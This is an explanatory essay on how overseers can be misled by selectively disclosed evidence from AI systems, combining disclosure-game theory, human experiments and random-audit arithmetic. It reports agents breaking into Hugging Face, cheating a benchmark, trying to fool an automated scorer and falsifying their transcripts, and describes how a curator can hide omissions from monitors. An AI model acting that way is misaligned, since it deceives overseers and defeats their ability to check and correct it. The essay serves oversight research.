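Suppose the inspector misses half of his visits, and the manager doesn't know which. Ronald Dye analysed this kind of uncertainty in 1985. If nothing arrives, there may be no certificate, in which case the average grade is still 3, or the system may be hiding a bad one. With these numbers, the system forwards a 3 or better and withholds a 1 or a 2, and the manager's best guess after silence is

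$$\frac{0.5\times 3+0.1\times 1+0.1\times 2}{0.5+0.1+0.1}\approx 2.57$$

The unravelling stops there, since a system with a 2 would do worse by forwarding its certificate. A system with a 1 gains more than a grade and a half by hiding it. If the inspector misses only one visit in ten, hiding helps only a system with a 1, but the manager still guesses that its grade is about 1.7. An honest system that never received a certificate loses out in both cases, because it can't prove that there was none.

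Jiang, in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, finds the same pattern across the later literature, where unravelling fails when the receiver doesn't know how much evidence the sender has and the sender can't prove that it has no more. In Hyun Song Shin's model, senders have an unknown mix of good and bad news and, in equilibrium, withhold all the bad news.

The warehouse manager is usually in this position. If she asks for footage of near misses and gets three clips, there may have been only three near misses, a camera may have been down, or the rest may have been deleted under the retention rules. The curator can hide an omission behind any of these innocent explanations, just as it could behind a missed visit, and this is easier when the camera network is unreliable.

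A curator can also choose where a log begins. Jiang's example is a new hedge fund, which trades with its own money for a trial period before it takes outside investors. The investors don't know when this period started, so the fund can leave out a poor first few months. A system that sends its logs "since the last software update" has similar freedom if the overseer doesn't know what came before.

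Jiang also proves that in equilibrium a fund sometimes leaves in early losses that it could have cut. If every fund with a poor record showed nothing, investors would think so badly of an empty record that a fund with only slightly more bad weeks than good would prefer to show everything. Funds with poor records therefore make different cuts, including some unflattering ones, and the extra bad weeks don't change what investors conclude. An overseer likewise can't treat a few embarrassing entries at the start of a log as proof that the log is complete.

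Requiring the system to show everything from the start doesn't solve the problem if the system can decide when to stop. In Lou's example, a professor whose research has a 20% chance of being good asks a dean for a raise. The dean gives a small raise if she puts the chance at 40% and a big one at 80%. A lenient test that good research always passes, and bad research passes three times in eight, would raise her estimate to exactly 40%. But she knows that after a pass he could secretly take a second, decisive test and mention it only if it went well, so a lone pass makes her wonder whether he has hidden a failure. He does better to take one test so strict that bad research passes only one time in sixteen. A pass then raises her estimate to 80%, and he has no reason to continue testing. AI systems can often rerun a test easily, so the dean's worry applies to any test result a system reports about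 itself.

Concealment gets worse when evidence passes through several people. Antić and Pei (2026), in *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations*, model a chain of people who each inherit some evidence, add one item, and pass on whatever will make the next person most optimistic. Antić and Pei prove that, in the equilibria they consider reasonable, everybody conceals everything except the most favourable kind of item as the chance of a failed handover approaches zero. In Dye's setting, by contrast, hiding shrinks as missed visits become rarer.

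This is because each good item also reveals a period in which bad items may have appeared and disappeared. When handovers rarely fail, these periods are longer, and only the strongest items outweigh the suspicion that the periods raise. Antić and Pei have parents and managers in mind, but a series of AI agents working from their predecessors' notes could have the same structure, if each agent benefits when the next one is optimistic.

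### Imitating a better site

A sender with a large dataset can trim it to match the complete dataset that a sender in a better state would have had. Gao proves that there is an equilibrium in which every sender either does this or submits all its data, so the receiver can never rule out that she is looking at everything.

Suppose nine in ten recordings are clean at a good site and six in ten at a bad one, and software flags the rest. A site holds either 600 or 900 recordings, and all four combinations of quality and size are equally likely. The manager can count the recordings she receives but doesn't know how many the site holds.

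| Site | What it submits | Probability she gives to "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 900 recordings | All 900: 810 clean, 90 flagged | 100% |
| Good, 600 recordings | All 600: 540 clean, 60 flagged | 50% |
| Bad, 900 recordings | 600 of them: 540 clean, 60 flagged | 50% |
| Bad, 600 recordings | All 600: 360 clean, 240 flagged | 0% |

The large bad site drops 300 of its 360 flagged recordings and so looks exactly like a small good site. It could have dropped all 360, but it keeps 60 because a small good site would have that many. Including those 60 makes the submission look candid and does not hurt the site.

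More data helps a bad site because trimming leaves it with fewer recordings. A bad site needs 900 recordings to pass for a good site with 600, and 9,000 to pass for one with 6,000. The small bad site could also trim its data to the right proportions, but it would end up with 400 recordings, which no good site in the example would submit. Gao finds that, in general, a sender with more data does at least as well as one with less for a given state. Honest senders with good news and little data lose out because they can't distinguish themselves from large senders with bad news. In the table, the small good site gets only 50%.

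If the manager knew that the site held 900 recordings, a submission of 600 would reveal that some had been left out, and hiding would unravel as before. Gao shows that the less certain the receiver is about the size of the dataset, the more room senders have to imitate better ones. This is a problem for overseers of AI agents, because the length of an agent's logs depends on how many attempts it made, how many copies of itself it started and how much each copy wrote down, all of which are hard to guess from outside.

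### Three balls out of fifty

Knowing the size of the record isn't enough if the overseer can inspect only a small part of it. In the certificate example, the system could prove its grade with one document, but no set of a hundred recordings can prove that a warehouse is safe. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) studies this limit with a model in which a sender holds $N$ pieces of evidence and can show at most $K$. In the equilibrium the paper focuses on, which goes back to Milgrom, the sender shows the best $K$ pieces.

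They use an urn that is equally likely to be red or yellow. In the red urn, 45% of the balls carry the letter A, the best letter, and in the yellow urn 10% do. The sender sees $N$ balls drawn from the urn, wants the receiver to believe that the urn is red, and shows her three. If every sender shows its best three balls, Bayes' rule gives these results for a receiver who sees three As:

| Balls drawn | Chance of at least three As, red urn | Chance of at least three As, yellow urn | Probability of red after seeing three As |
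|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 0.1% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 7% | 93% |
| 50 | nearly 100% | 89% | 53% |

With fifty balls to choose from, almost any sender can find three As, so the receiver learns next to nothing from them. Farina and colleagues prove that if there is a fixed number of kinds of evidence and every kind can occur in every state, the amount the receiver can learn shrinks to zero as $N$ grows. The warehouse example has already reached that point, because the bad site has 9,500 clean recordings and only 100 places to fill.

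Scepticism can't solve this. A manager who correctly discounts the hundred clean recordings is back at the 50% she started with. If she instead assumes the worst, she condemns every good site, because a bad site could match any hundred recordings that a good one sends. Unravelling requires good senders to be able to do something that bad senders can't copy. Offering to let the manager pick the recordings herself might qualify, but then the curator no longer chooses them.

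The row for ten balls is more encouraging. A red urn nearly always yields at least three As in ten draws and a yellow one seldom does, so the receiver learns a lot from whether she is shown three As. The model predicts that she will do better when she sees the best three of ten draws than when only three balls are drawn and she sees them all.

In 2021, Alfredo Di Tillio, Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen worked out when selection helps a reader who expects it. According to Farina and colleagues' summary, the answer depends on the tail of the distribution that the evidence comes from. Suppose each recording gives a score equal to the site's true quality plus a random error, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and +10. A recording drawn at random is typically off by about 6 points. If the curator shows the highest-scoring of 100 recordings, its error is almost certainly close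 to +10. A manager who knows this subtracts 9.8 and is typically off by only 0.2 points. If the errors were occasionally enormous, the highest of 100 scores would mostly reflect luck.

So a curator that always picks the most flattering item can be more informative than a random draw. But the manager has to know the size of the pool, the distribution of the errors and the curator's rule, and the highest scores must still distinguish good sites from bad ones. A score of "no violation visible" doesn't do this, because every site reaches it.

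### Which way the system wants to push

An overseer can treat silence as a bad sign only if she knows what the sender wants her to believe. Gao describes the 1981 result as applying to receivers who know that the sender wants to prove a high value. An overseer may not know what an AI system wants to prove. Suppose the inspector's certificate grades the system's capability. One system may benefit from a high grade because it brings more work, while another may benefit from a low grade because its developers put tighter controls on capable systems.

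If the manager considers both aims equally likely, systems continue to withhold some grades. Systems that want a high guess forward a 4 or a 5 and withhold a 1 or a 2, and systems that want a low guess do the reverse. The withheld grades average 3, so the manager guesses 3 when she receives nothing, and no system gains by changing what it does.

Full scepticism is the right response only to a sender with a known motive to look good. A fully sceptical manager would misjudge a curator that shared her aims and had left out forty false alarms to save her time.

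### How people read silence

The argument also assumes that the receiver draws the harshest justified conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested this with a game much like the certificate example. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could report it truthfully or stay silent. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for accuracy, while the sender earned more for a high guess. In the main sessions, 324 people, mostly undergraduates, played 45 rounds.

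Senders reported a 4 or a 5 more than 90% of the time and a 3 more than 80% of the time. But they reported a 2 only 44.5% of the time, where theory predicts 100%, and a 1 only 11% of the time. Hiding a 2 was more profitable than reporting it, because receivers who got no feedback guessed between 2.2 and 2.3 on average when the sender reported nothing.

Some of the hidden numbers really were 2s and 3s, so receivers weren't wrong merely because they guessed above 1. Their guesses should be compared with the average number that senders hid, and they were too high by that measure too. In a version with numbers from 1 to 10, the hidden numbers averaged 2.6 and the guesses 3.4. Receivers understood that almost nobody reports a 1, but they underestimated how often senders report a 2 or a 3, so they overestimated the chance that silence meant one of these. Raising the stakes tenfold didn't reduce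 their errors. Many people who switched between roles hid numbers shrewdly as senders but then interpreted silence naively as receivers.

When players learned the true number after every round, the overestimate had almost disappeared by the last fifteen rounds. Near the end, players saw statistics on how often senders had reported each number, but these made no significant difference. Jin and colleagues conclude that feedback has to be fast and precise to produce full disclosure. An overseer would get such feedback only if she regularly found out what was in the recordings the curator held back.

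An omission is even easier to miss when the sender discloses something else. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, a later experiment, raised the number of attributes that a sender could disclose from one to two. It found that senders expected receivers to grow more suspicious of an attribute left out, especially if the other was disclosed, but receivers did not. A manager who gets full speed logs but no footage from the loading bay may feel reassured by the logs when she should wonder about the loading bay.

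### How people read a selection

People can also draw the wrong conclusion when a curator sends a hundred recordings rather than none. In *What You See Is All There Is* (2020), Enke studied how people form beliefs when they see only some of the available information and know the rule that determines which. A substantial fraction took the average of what they saw as the average of everything. Many did not think of the missing information at all, and the error became more common as the problem became harder to compute. In a 2017 version of the paper, Enke reports that some participants corrected fully for the selection while many ignored it completely. If overseers divide in the same way, their average error is a poor predictor of any one overseer's error.

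Farina and colleagues had 414 students at Columbia and New York University play the urn game. Senders saw the colour of the urn and the balls drawn from it, then showed receivers at most one or at most three of the balls. Receivers guessed how likely the urn was to be red. Each person kept the same role for 30 rounds and saw after every round which balls the sender could have shown. The researchers analysed the last 15 rounds.

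When senders could show every ball, they held back about a third. With 10 or 50 balls to choose from, they instead selected balls with good letters to fill almost all the places they had.

Receivers allowed for selection, but not enough. When the only ball drawn was an A, receivers put the chance of a red urn at 82% on average, which is about right. When the A was chosen from 50 balls, they put it at 64%, although the chance would be only about 50% if every sender showed its best ball. Given how senders actually behaved, guesses with 50 balls were still 10 to 12 percentage points too high. These errors were about as large as those receivers made when a sender showed nothing, but selection did more damage overall because it was far more common than showing nothing.

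The next table compares correlations between the true colour and the receiver's guess, where 1 means perfect knowledge and 0 means none. The middle column gives the correlation for an ideal receiver who knew how senders behaved.

| Balls shown, out of balls drawn | Predicted by the model | Ideal receiver | Real receivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
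| 1 of 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 of 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

Moderate selection helped real receivers little, if at all. An ideal receiver would have learned more from the best three of ten than from three out of three, but real receivers improved only from 0.59 to 0.62, which could be chance.

With 50 balls, the evidence was more informative than the model predicted, partly because a minority of senders were what Farina and colleagues call deception-averse. In the three-of-50 game, these senders, 17% of the total, showed their best balls when the urn was red but often showed their worst when it was yellow. They earned about 51 points a round, against 65 for senders who always picked the best. An overseer can't count on an untrusted AI system to make the same sacrifice, so the column of predictions may be the better guide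 to how informative a curator's selection is.

They also consider a rule that the sender must fill every place. It would change little when there is plenty to select from, because senders fill the places anyway. For example, requiring a hundred recordings would not affect a curator that was already going to send a hundred. They argue that letting senders show more always benefits the receiver, which is true in their model. In the experiment, though, the figure for real receivers fell from 0.23 to 0.15 when senders could show three balls of 50 instead of one. That drop is too uncertain to count as harm, but it is no sign of a benefit either.

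These receivers had advantages that an overseer lacks. They knew how many balls the sender had, what each urn contained and what the sender wanted, and they got feedback every round. But they were students playing for small sums, and a trained investigator might do better. The experiments suggest that people correct too little for selection, not that they ignore it. Cao and Sun (2026) note this in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, although they model a receiver who makes no correction at all.

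### Looking for errors and finding support

An overseer who distrusts a selection can also do her own research. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested how well people check an AI system's answers when they can search the whole web. They gave 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom 48 questions each, with two possible answers per question, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants first said how likely they thought each answer was to be correct. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, a 2023 model that they knew was usually but not always right. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final judgement.

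GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. After doing their own research, participants were right on 73% to 74%, so they would have done about as well by accepting every answer without checking. When GPT-4 was wrong, seeing its answer made them more confident in that answer, and their research increased their confidence further on average. Research increased their confidence less when GPT-4 was wrong than when it was right, so it did give them some information about which answers were correct.

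Participants' notes suggest why. Several treated finding nothing against the answer as support for it. One, whose confidence in a wrong answer had risen, reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". A manager who feels reassured after watching a hundred clean recordings makes a similar mistake, but in this study nobody had removed the contrary evidence. The participants hadn't found it in 20 minutes, in fields they didn't know. Recchia and colleagues caution that results might differ with experts, easier questions or stronger methods of checking.

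For each answer, half of the participants also received six research questions to help them check it. GPT-4, the model under test, had written these questions, so it was in effect suggesting where to look for its own mistakes. This group did no better than the other, and did slightly worse in the first of two waves. For the twelve questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, experts later judged that only 39% of its suggested research questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

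## AI-selected transcripts in the 2026 investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating what the agents had done and why. They had far more material than they could read, and they published both their findings and how they got their evidence.

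The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an AI system can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them and meant each to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages on a shared board, and about 700 of these joined the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety.

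OpenAI chose which transcripts the researchers received. Each transcript records one agent's run, including its actions and written reasoning. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, then picked out most of the passages that the researchers read. Sol was also one of the models under investigation, since about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. Nearly all the others ran on an unreleased internal model.

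### Three visits

The researchers had planned one two-day visit. OpenAI invited them back twice, and the set of transcripts changed as they asked about it.

| Visit | Transcripts available | How OpenAI chose them | Share of activity covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, later about 285 | Not yet clear to the researchers | Unknown |
| August 5–6 | The same 285 | Keywords linked to the break-in | Roughly 30% of messages about the attack |
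| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | Mostly by a search for the board's address | A bit over 90% of activity on the board |

Late on the last day of the first visit, OpenAI also gave them a copy of the message board with about 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files that the agents had split up to send. The rest included about 63,000 ordinary messages.

In their first draft, the researchers wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions, partly because they didn't know how OpenAI had compiled the transcripts or what was missing. On August 3 they sent OpenAI a proposal for a broader set of data. They offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gap, and OpenAI accepted, saying the full set would take substantial extra time to assemble.

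They learned on the second visit that OpenAI had searched for "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps". This is a sensible way to start investigating a break-in, but it finds only what the searcher already knows to look for. It could miss an agent that contributed in an unexpected way.

The researchers used the board to estimate how much they were missing. They drew 100 messages at random, found 15 that concerned the attack, and traced three of those to authors among the 285 transcripts. Because the sample was so small, the true share of attack messages with authors in the set could plausibly have been anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI then drew 2,000 random messages, of which about 300 clearly concerned the attack, and traced 25% of those to the set. After allowing for authors that the tracing had probably missed, the share was roughly 30%.

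The researchers could not have worked this out from the 285 transcripts. They needed a separate record of what the agents had written, and they happened to have one because the agents had left their messages on a shared system.

Wijk and colleagues don't accuse OpenAI of picking flattering transcripts, and a search for signs of intrusion would be unlikely to favor them. OpenAI's larger sample confirmed the gap, and the company then supplied a better set. Still, the original selection, though made in good faith, had left out more than two-thirds of the activity the researchers had come to study.

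### Tracing a hundred messages

For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym transcript from either model between July 7 and July 13 that contained the board's address. The search found 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. The new rule doesn't depend on anyone's view of which transcripts matter, and an outsider can see what it would leave out.

The researchers then repeated their check on the larger set. They randomly selected 100 messages that agents had posted on the board that week, excluding file fragments. They told an analysis agent running on Sol to search all the transcripts for the exact action that had produced each message. It found the action for 93. For six more, it found the likely author but not the action, mostly because the transcript ended too early or a system reset had erased that part. It couldn't find an author for the last one.

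Wijk and colleagues concluded that agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They estimated that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it, because many transcripts had small gaps. The first figure is a best estimate. If one message in a sample of a hundred has no known author, the true share of such messages could still be as high as about 5%.

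Checking whether the set is complete is one of the safer jobs to give an untrusted analyst, even though Sol would then search the same set. When Sol claims to have found the author of a message, it has to point to a place in a transcript, and a person can look there. If it overlooks an author, the set appears less complete than it is, which is the less dangerous mistake. Because the researchers drew the hundred messages at random, the result is evidence about the whole board.

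The check has a blind spot, though, because it relies on the same board as the search. If an agent had attacked Hugging Face without ever using the board, the search would have missed its transcript, and the check would not have revealed the omission because none of the hundred messages would have come from that agent. The researchers knew that agents had also communicated elsewhere. Their scans suggested that little of the relevant communication took place there, but they mostly scanned transcripts of agents that had used the board.

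OpenAI copied the board on July 20, after agents had gained further access to its infrastructure. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had deleted or edited entries to any important extent, but they can't rule it out.

### What the first set had not shown

Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote on X that the team's understanding of the incident "shifted greatly" on the third visit. The researchers did not discover until then that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. They also learned how the main projects on the board fitted together and that one agent had coordinated much of the work there.

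Messages on the board had repeatedly mentioned "PHASEONE", which was part of the coordinating agent's name. The researchers had taken it to be a phase of some project. Once they had transcripts from nearly all the agents that had posted on the board, they could see which agents had written and read a message and what each was trying to do at the time. Before that, they hadn't been sure that a name on the board always belonged to the same agent.

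The final report treats the attack on Hugging Face as an offshoot of a larger effort to cheat on the benchmark. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, and looked for ways to fool it. The researchers believe this effort accounted for most of the agents' activity on the board from the evening of July 9 until the attack began. A search for signs of intrusion would tend to miss agents that helped with the cheating but not the break-in. The first set was therefore probably unrepresentative as well as incomplete, though Wijk and colleagues don't compare the two sets on this point.

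The extra transcripts can't take all the credit. The third visit also gave the researchers two more days, and OpenAI had by then raised the limit on how much text they could process with Sol from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. (A token is a short piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word.)

Reviewers can also have a transcript and fail to notice what is in it. An earlier scan for deception missed the falsified passages, and the researchers found them only during follow-up work. They then scanned specifically for tampering and found at least 96 affected transcripts, about 7% of the set, but even that scan missed some cases they already knew about. All the falsified passages they found were small tests and easy to recognise. A more careful falsification would have been harder to spot. The transcripts were therefore not entirely complete or authentic even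 before Sol began selecting from them.

### How Sol chose what people read

The researchers ran twelve scans over the full set, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or trying to warn them. In each scan, Sol went through every transcript in stretches, listed the entries that best showed the behaviour, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another analysis agent then read the top-rated entries and a random selection of the others, searched some transcripts further, and wrote up its conclusions with the most noteworthy anecdotes.

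The researchers mostly worked from these write-ups and the passages the agents had picked out. They also read some passages chosen at random and others that OpenAI's staff had pointed out. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and for three of the twelve scans the researchers didn't have time to absorb much of the final analysis.

Sol went beyond a curator's role of selecting transcripts by also summarising and interpreting them, and it made mistakes. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. In Greenblatt's experience, the agents' output often lacked key details or was wrong, overconfident or very hard to follow.

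Some of the errors favoured the agents under investigation, as Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, Wijk called the analysis "very credulous". In one case, an agent had submitted malicious material to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analysis agent that wrote up the episode didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked a second analysis agent to review the behaviour, it suggested that the first write-up might have made it sound too serious.

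Wijk and colleagues therefore warn that the anecdotes Sol selected may give too charitable a picture of the agents' reasoning and deception, and may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. That exaggeration would make the incident look more alarming, so readers can't correct for Sol's influence simply by assuming that everything was worse than reported.

The researchers also consider whether Sol misled them on purpose. During the incident, agents running on Sol had cooperated at length with other agents on things they knew were unwanted. Reading about that cooperation might have made an analysis agent more inclined to join in. The researchers noticed no case of Sol lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have caught one. Greenblatt adds that they had no strong reason to expect sabotage.

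The researchers found no sign that Sol was shading its reports, but how reassuring that is depends on how likely they were to notice. If someone had put the chance of shading at 5% beforehand, and the researchers would have caught it half the time, finding nothing would lower the chance to about 2.6%. If they would have caught it one time in ten, the chance would still be about 4.5%. These numbers are illustrative, but the researchers' doubts about their ability to detect lying suggest that the lower detection rate is closer to the truth.

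The doubt hardly affects findings based on passages that a person has read, such as one in which an agent acknowledges that Hugging Face's systems are off limits and carries on. Claims that something was rare or absent are much more doubtful. The scans found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting people, and few signs that agents wanted to deceive people as opposed to automated checks. If Sol overlooked such passages, or read them too kindly, both counts would be too low. OpenAI's researchers said that their own monitoring for severe deception had found nothing notable so far, which is some support, though that work was unfinished.

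### Another test of AI investigators

*how good are slop vestigators*, a September 2026 post, presents a benchmark called MessageBoardAuditBench. It uses records from a different message board, which OpenAI's agents had set up on an obscure German wiki and human researchers had already investigated. Twelve models each had up to two hours to write a short report on the records. A language model scored the reports on how many of the researchers' findings they included and how well their summaries described what happened.

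Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, 51.5%, although another Claude model took over part of the work in some of its runs. Sol came second with 48.6%. These results suggest that switching to another company's model would not have given the researchers much better analysis, though it would have avoided having a participant in the incident analyze it.

The benchmark also tested for favouritism towards particular companies. OpenAI's models were much less likely than others to conclude that the agents came from an AI laboratory. They remained reluctant to do so when the benchmark's creators changed the names in the records to make the agents seem to be Anthropic's. Sol drew the conclusion somewhat more often after the change, scoring 24% on these findings against 15% with the original names. Across the models, the creators found no statistically significant loyalty to a particular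 company. This is evidence against models covering up for a favoured company, but a general reluctance to blame any laboratory would still distort an investigation.

A reader of the benchmark pointed out that it gave the models a fixed set of records. It therefore doesn't test whether they can notice that records are missing and know what to ask for, which was much of the difficulty in the Hugging Face case. In the real investigation, it was people who pressed OpenAI for more records.

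### Whether people could have done it alone

Wijk and colleagues say that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible without AI in the time they had. The transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens. If they averaged only 2 million, 1,300 transcripts would contain nearly 2 billion words. One person would need more than sixty years of full-time work to read that much at the pace Passi and Singh assume for reading an agent's log. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free.

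This is a good reason for the investigators not to have read everything themselves, but it doesn't mean Sol had to choose most of what they read. With more time, they could have read more randomly chosen passages and compared them with Sol's selection. They could also have developed better instructions for the analysis agents, which they believe would have removed part of the problem. They think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors.

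Time was short partly because of the terms. But Greenblatt doubts that the problem is unique to this case. No single analysis agent could take in more than a tiny fraction of the transcripts either, and he thinks the difficulty of understanding incidents is growing faster than the help people get from better models.

### OpenAI's terms

The agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions and the period from June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the data came from the last week. The researchers saw one transcript from before July 6, which OpenAI supplied at their request, and had to rely on the company's assurance that they were missing no critical steps. The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and what the agents did to OpenAI's own infrastructure after July 13.

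According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had said beforehand that a thorough investigation would require, among other things, running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and eventually got nearly complete transcripts for one week. They could not run the internal model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI said it had withdrawn that model from its own researchers too.

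OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The researchers kept the right to say whether the company had removed anything important, even if they could not describe it, and they stated that it had not. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they did not have this right in a separate pilot of embedded evaluators at OpenAI. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim snippets of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public one. Readers of the public report therefore see only part of what was already a selection, with the researchers' paraphrases replacing some of the original words.

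METR took no payment for the work. But Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They say this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told the New York Times that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thinks the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure is better evidence of how serious the incident was. In the same report in The Indian Express, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argued that if outsiders can inspect nuclear and aviation systems without endangering trade secrets, they can inspect AI companies too. An OpenAI spokesperson called the collaboration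 an important precedent and said the company would use what it had learned to better support future investigations.

The objection about time and transcripts is weaker than it would have been after the first visit, because OpenAI twice let the researchers return and gave them most of what they asked for. The objection about scope still stands. The researchers could show that transcripts were missing by comparing them with the board, but they had no similar record to check for the events that the agreement left out.

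In November 2026, OpenAI announced further assessments by METR and three other organisations. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases the company can approve the teams' members and choose which employees they may speak to. (The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI.) Choosing the employees would again let OpenAI select part of the evidence used to assess it.

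## Random samples the AI system cannot predict or influence

A safety manager who can't work out what the AI system left out can stop it from choosing what she inspects. In a *random audit*, she or someone she trusts numbers all 10,000 recordings, uses a random number generator to pick 100 of them, and asks for exactly those files. If the system fails to deliver one, she knows which one is missing. If it delivers all 100 and none shows a violation, how much she can conclude depends mainly on how many violations she is worried about.

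### The chance of drawing at least one bad recording

Suppose a record contains $N$ items, $K$ of them bad, and the overseer draws $n$ without drawing any item twice. The first draw misses the bad items with probability $(N-K)/N$. If it does, $N-1$ items remain and $N-K-1$ of them are good, so the second draw misses with probability $(N-K-1)/(N-1)$, and so on. Multiplying the $n$ fractions gives the chance that the whole sample is clean. The chance of at least one bad item is therefore

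$$P=1-\frac{N-K}{N}\cdot\frac{N-K-1}{N-1}\cdots\frac{N-K-n+1}{N-n+1}=1-\binom{N-K}{n}\Big/\binom{N}{n}$$

If the sample is small compared with the record, this is close to $1-(1-K/N)^n$. For the warehouse's 10,000 recordings, the exact formula gives these results:

| Bad recordings in the archive | Chance that 100 reviews include one | Reviews needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99.4% | about 60 |
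| 100 | 64% | about 290 |
| 50 | 40% | about 580 |
| 10 | 10% | about 2,590 |
| 1 | 1% | 9,500 |

A hundred reviews are almost certain to find a violation at a site with 500, but at a site with 50 they will more often than not miss them all. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 50, the manager needs a sample large enough that the chance of missing them all is only 5%. The approximation gives $\ln 0.05/\ln 0.995\approx 598$ reviews. The exact figure is about 580, because she never reviews the same recording twice. Either figure is nearly six times the number of reviews she has time for.

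If a random sample of 100 recordings contains no violations, that is good evidence against widespread violations. If the archive held 294 or more bad recordings, a sample this clean would come up less than 5% of the time, so she can rule out a violation rate above about 3% with 95% confidence. A common shortcut for estimating this limit is to divide 3 by the number of clean reviews. But she can't tell a site with no violations from one with 50. If she considered these two cases equally likely beforehand, the clean sample lowers the probability of 50 violations only to 38%. If the alternative is a single violation, its probability falls only from 50% to 49.7%.

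The number of recordings an overseer needs to review depends mostly on the share that are bad, not on the size of the archive. If 0.5% of a million recordings were bad, about 600 reviews would give a 95% chance of finding one. This makes sampling attractive for systems that produce huge records. It helps much less against a fixed number of bad acts. If only 50 of the million recordings were bad, the same chance of finding one would take about 58,000 reviews.

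Two sets of safety tests from 2026 show how widely the rate of bad runs can vary. According to the August newsletter of the AI governance company Holistic AI (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic found three incidents of unauthorised access to real production systems in a review of 141,006 runs. A random sample of 31 of the institute's runs would have had a 95% chance of including at least one with an unsanctioned action. To have the same chance of including one of Anthropic's three incidents, a sample would have needed about 89,000 runs. A sample of 100 would have had a 0.2% chance. Both counts include only what the reviewers found, so the true rates may be higher.

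### What a random sample misses

Random sampling is a good way to estimate how often a system breaks ordinary rules, but an overseer who fears one disastrous act needs a check that covers every action. If the warehouse system disables a fire alarm once a month, a manager who reviews 100 recordings each month has a 1% chance of seeing it in a given month and an 11% chance over a year. She would also see it only after the fact, which is too late if there has been a fire. In the most serious of the UK institute's runs, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. Security monitoring caught it by flagging traffic to Tor, an anonymity network. A random review of one run in ten would have had a 90% chance of missing that run.

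A reviewer can detect some violations only by looking at several items together. For example, one recording might show the system unlocking a gate, and another, an hour later, a forklift driving through it into a pedestrian-only area. Each recording looks normal by itself. The chance that a random sample of 100 recordings includes both is about one in 10,000, and for an act spread over three recordings it is about one in a million. Even if the archive held 500 such pairs, the manager would have only about a 5% chance of drawing a complete one, compared with 99% for 500 violations that each fit in a single recording.

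The problem is worse when several agents work together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the planning behind a decision may be spread across many agents' contexts and handoffs, so no single log contains the whole chain of reasoning. A reviewer could carefully read a log sampled from the middle of a violation and find nothing wrong.

A reviewer may also fail to recognise a bad item she has drawn. If she recognises bad items with probability $s$, her chance of catching at least one falls to about $1-(1-sK/N)^n$. With a hundred reviews, a reviewer who recognises half of the bad items she draws has a 92% chance of catching at least one if there are 500 violations, but only a 22% chance if there are 50. If the system has disguised its violations so well that $s$ is zero, more reviews won't help.

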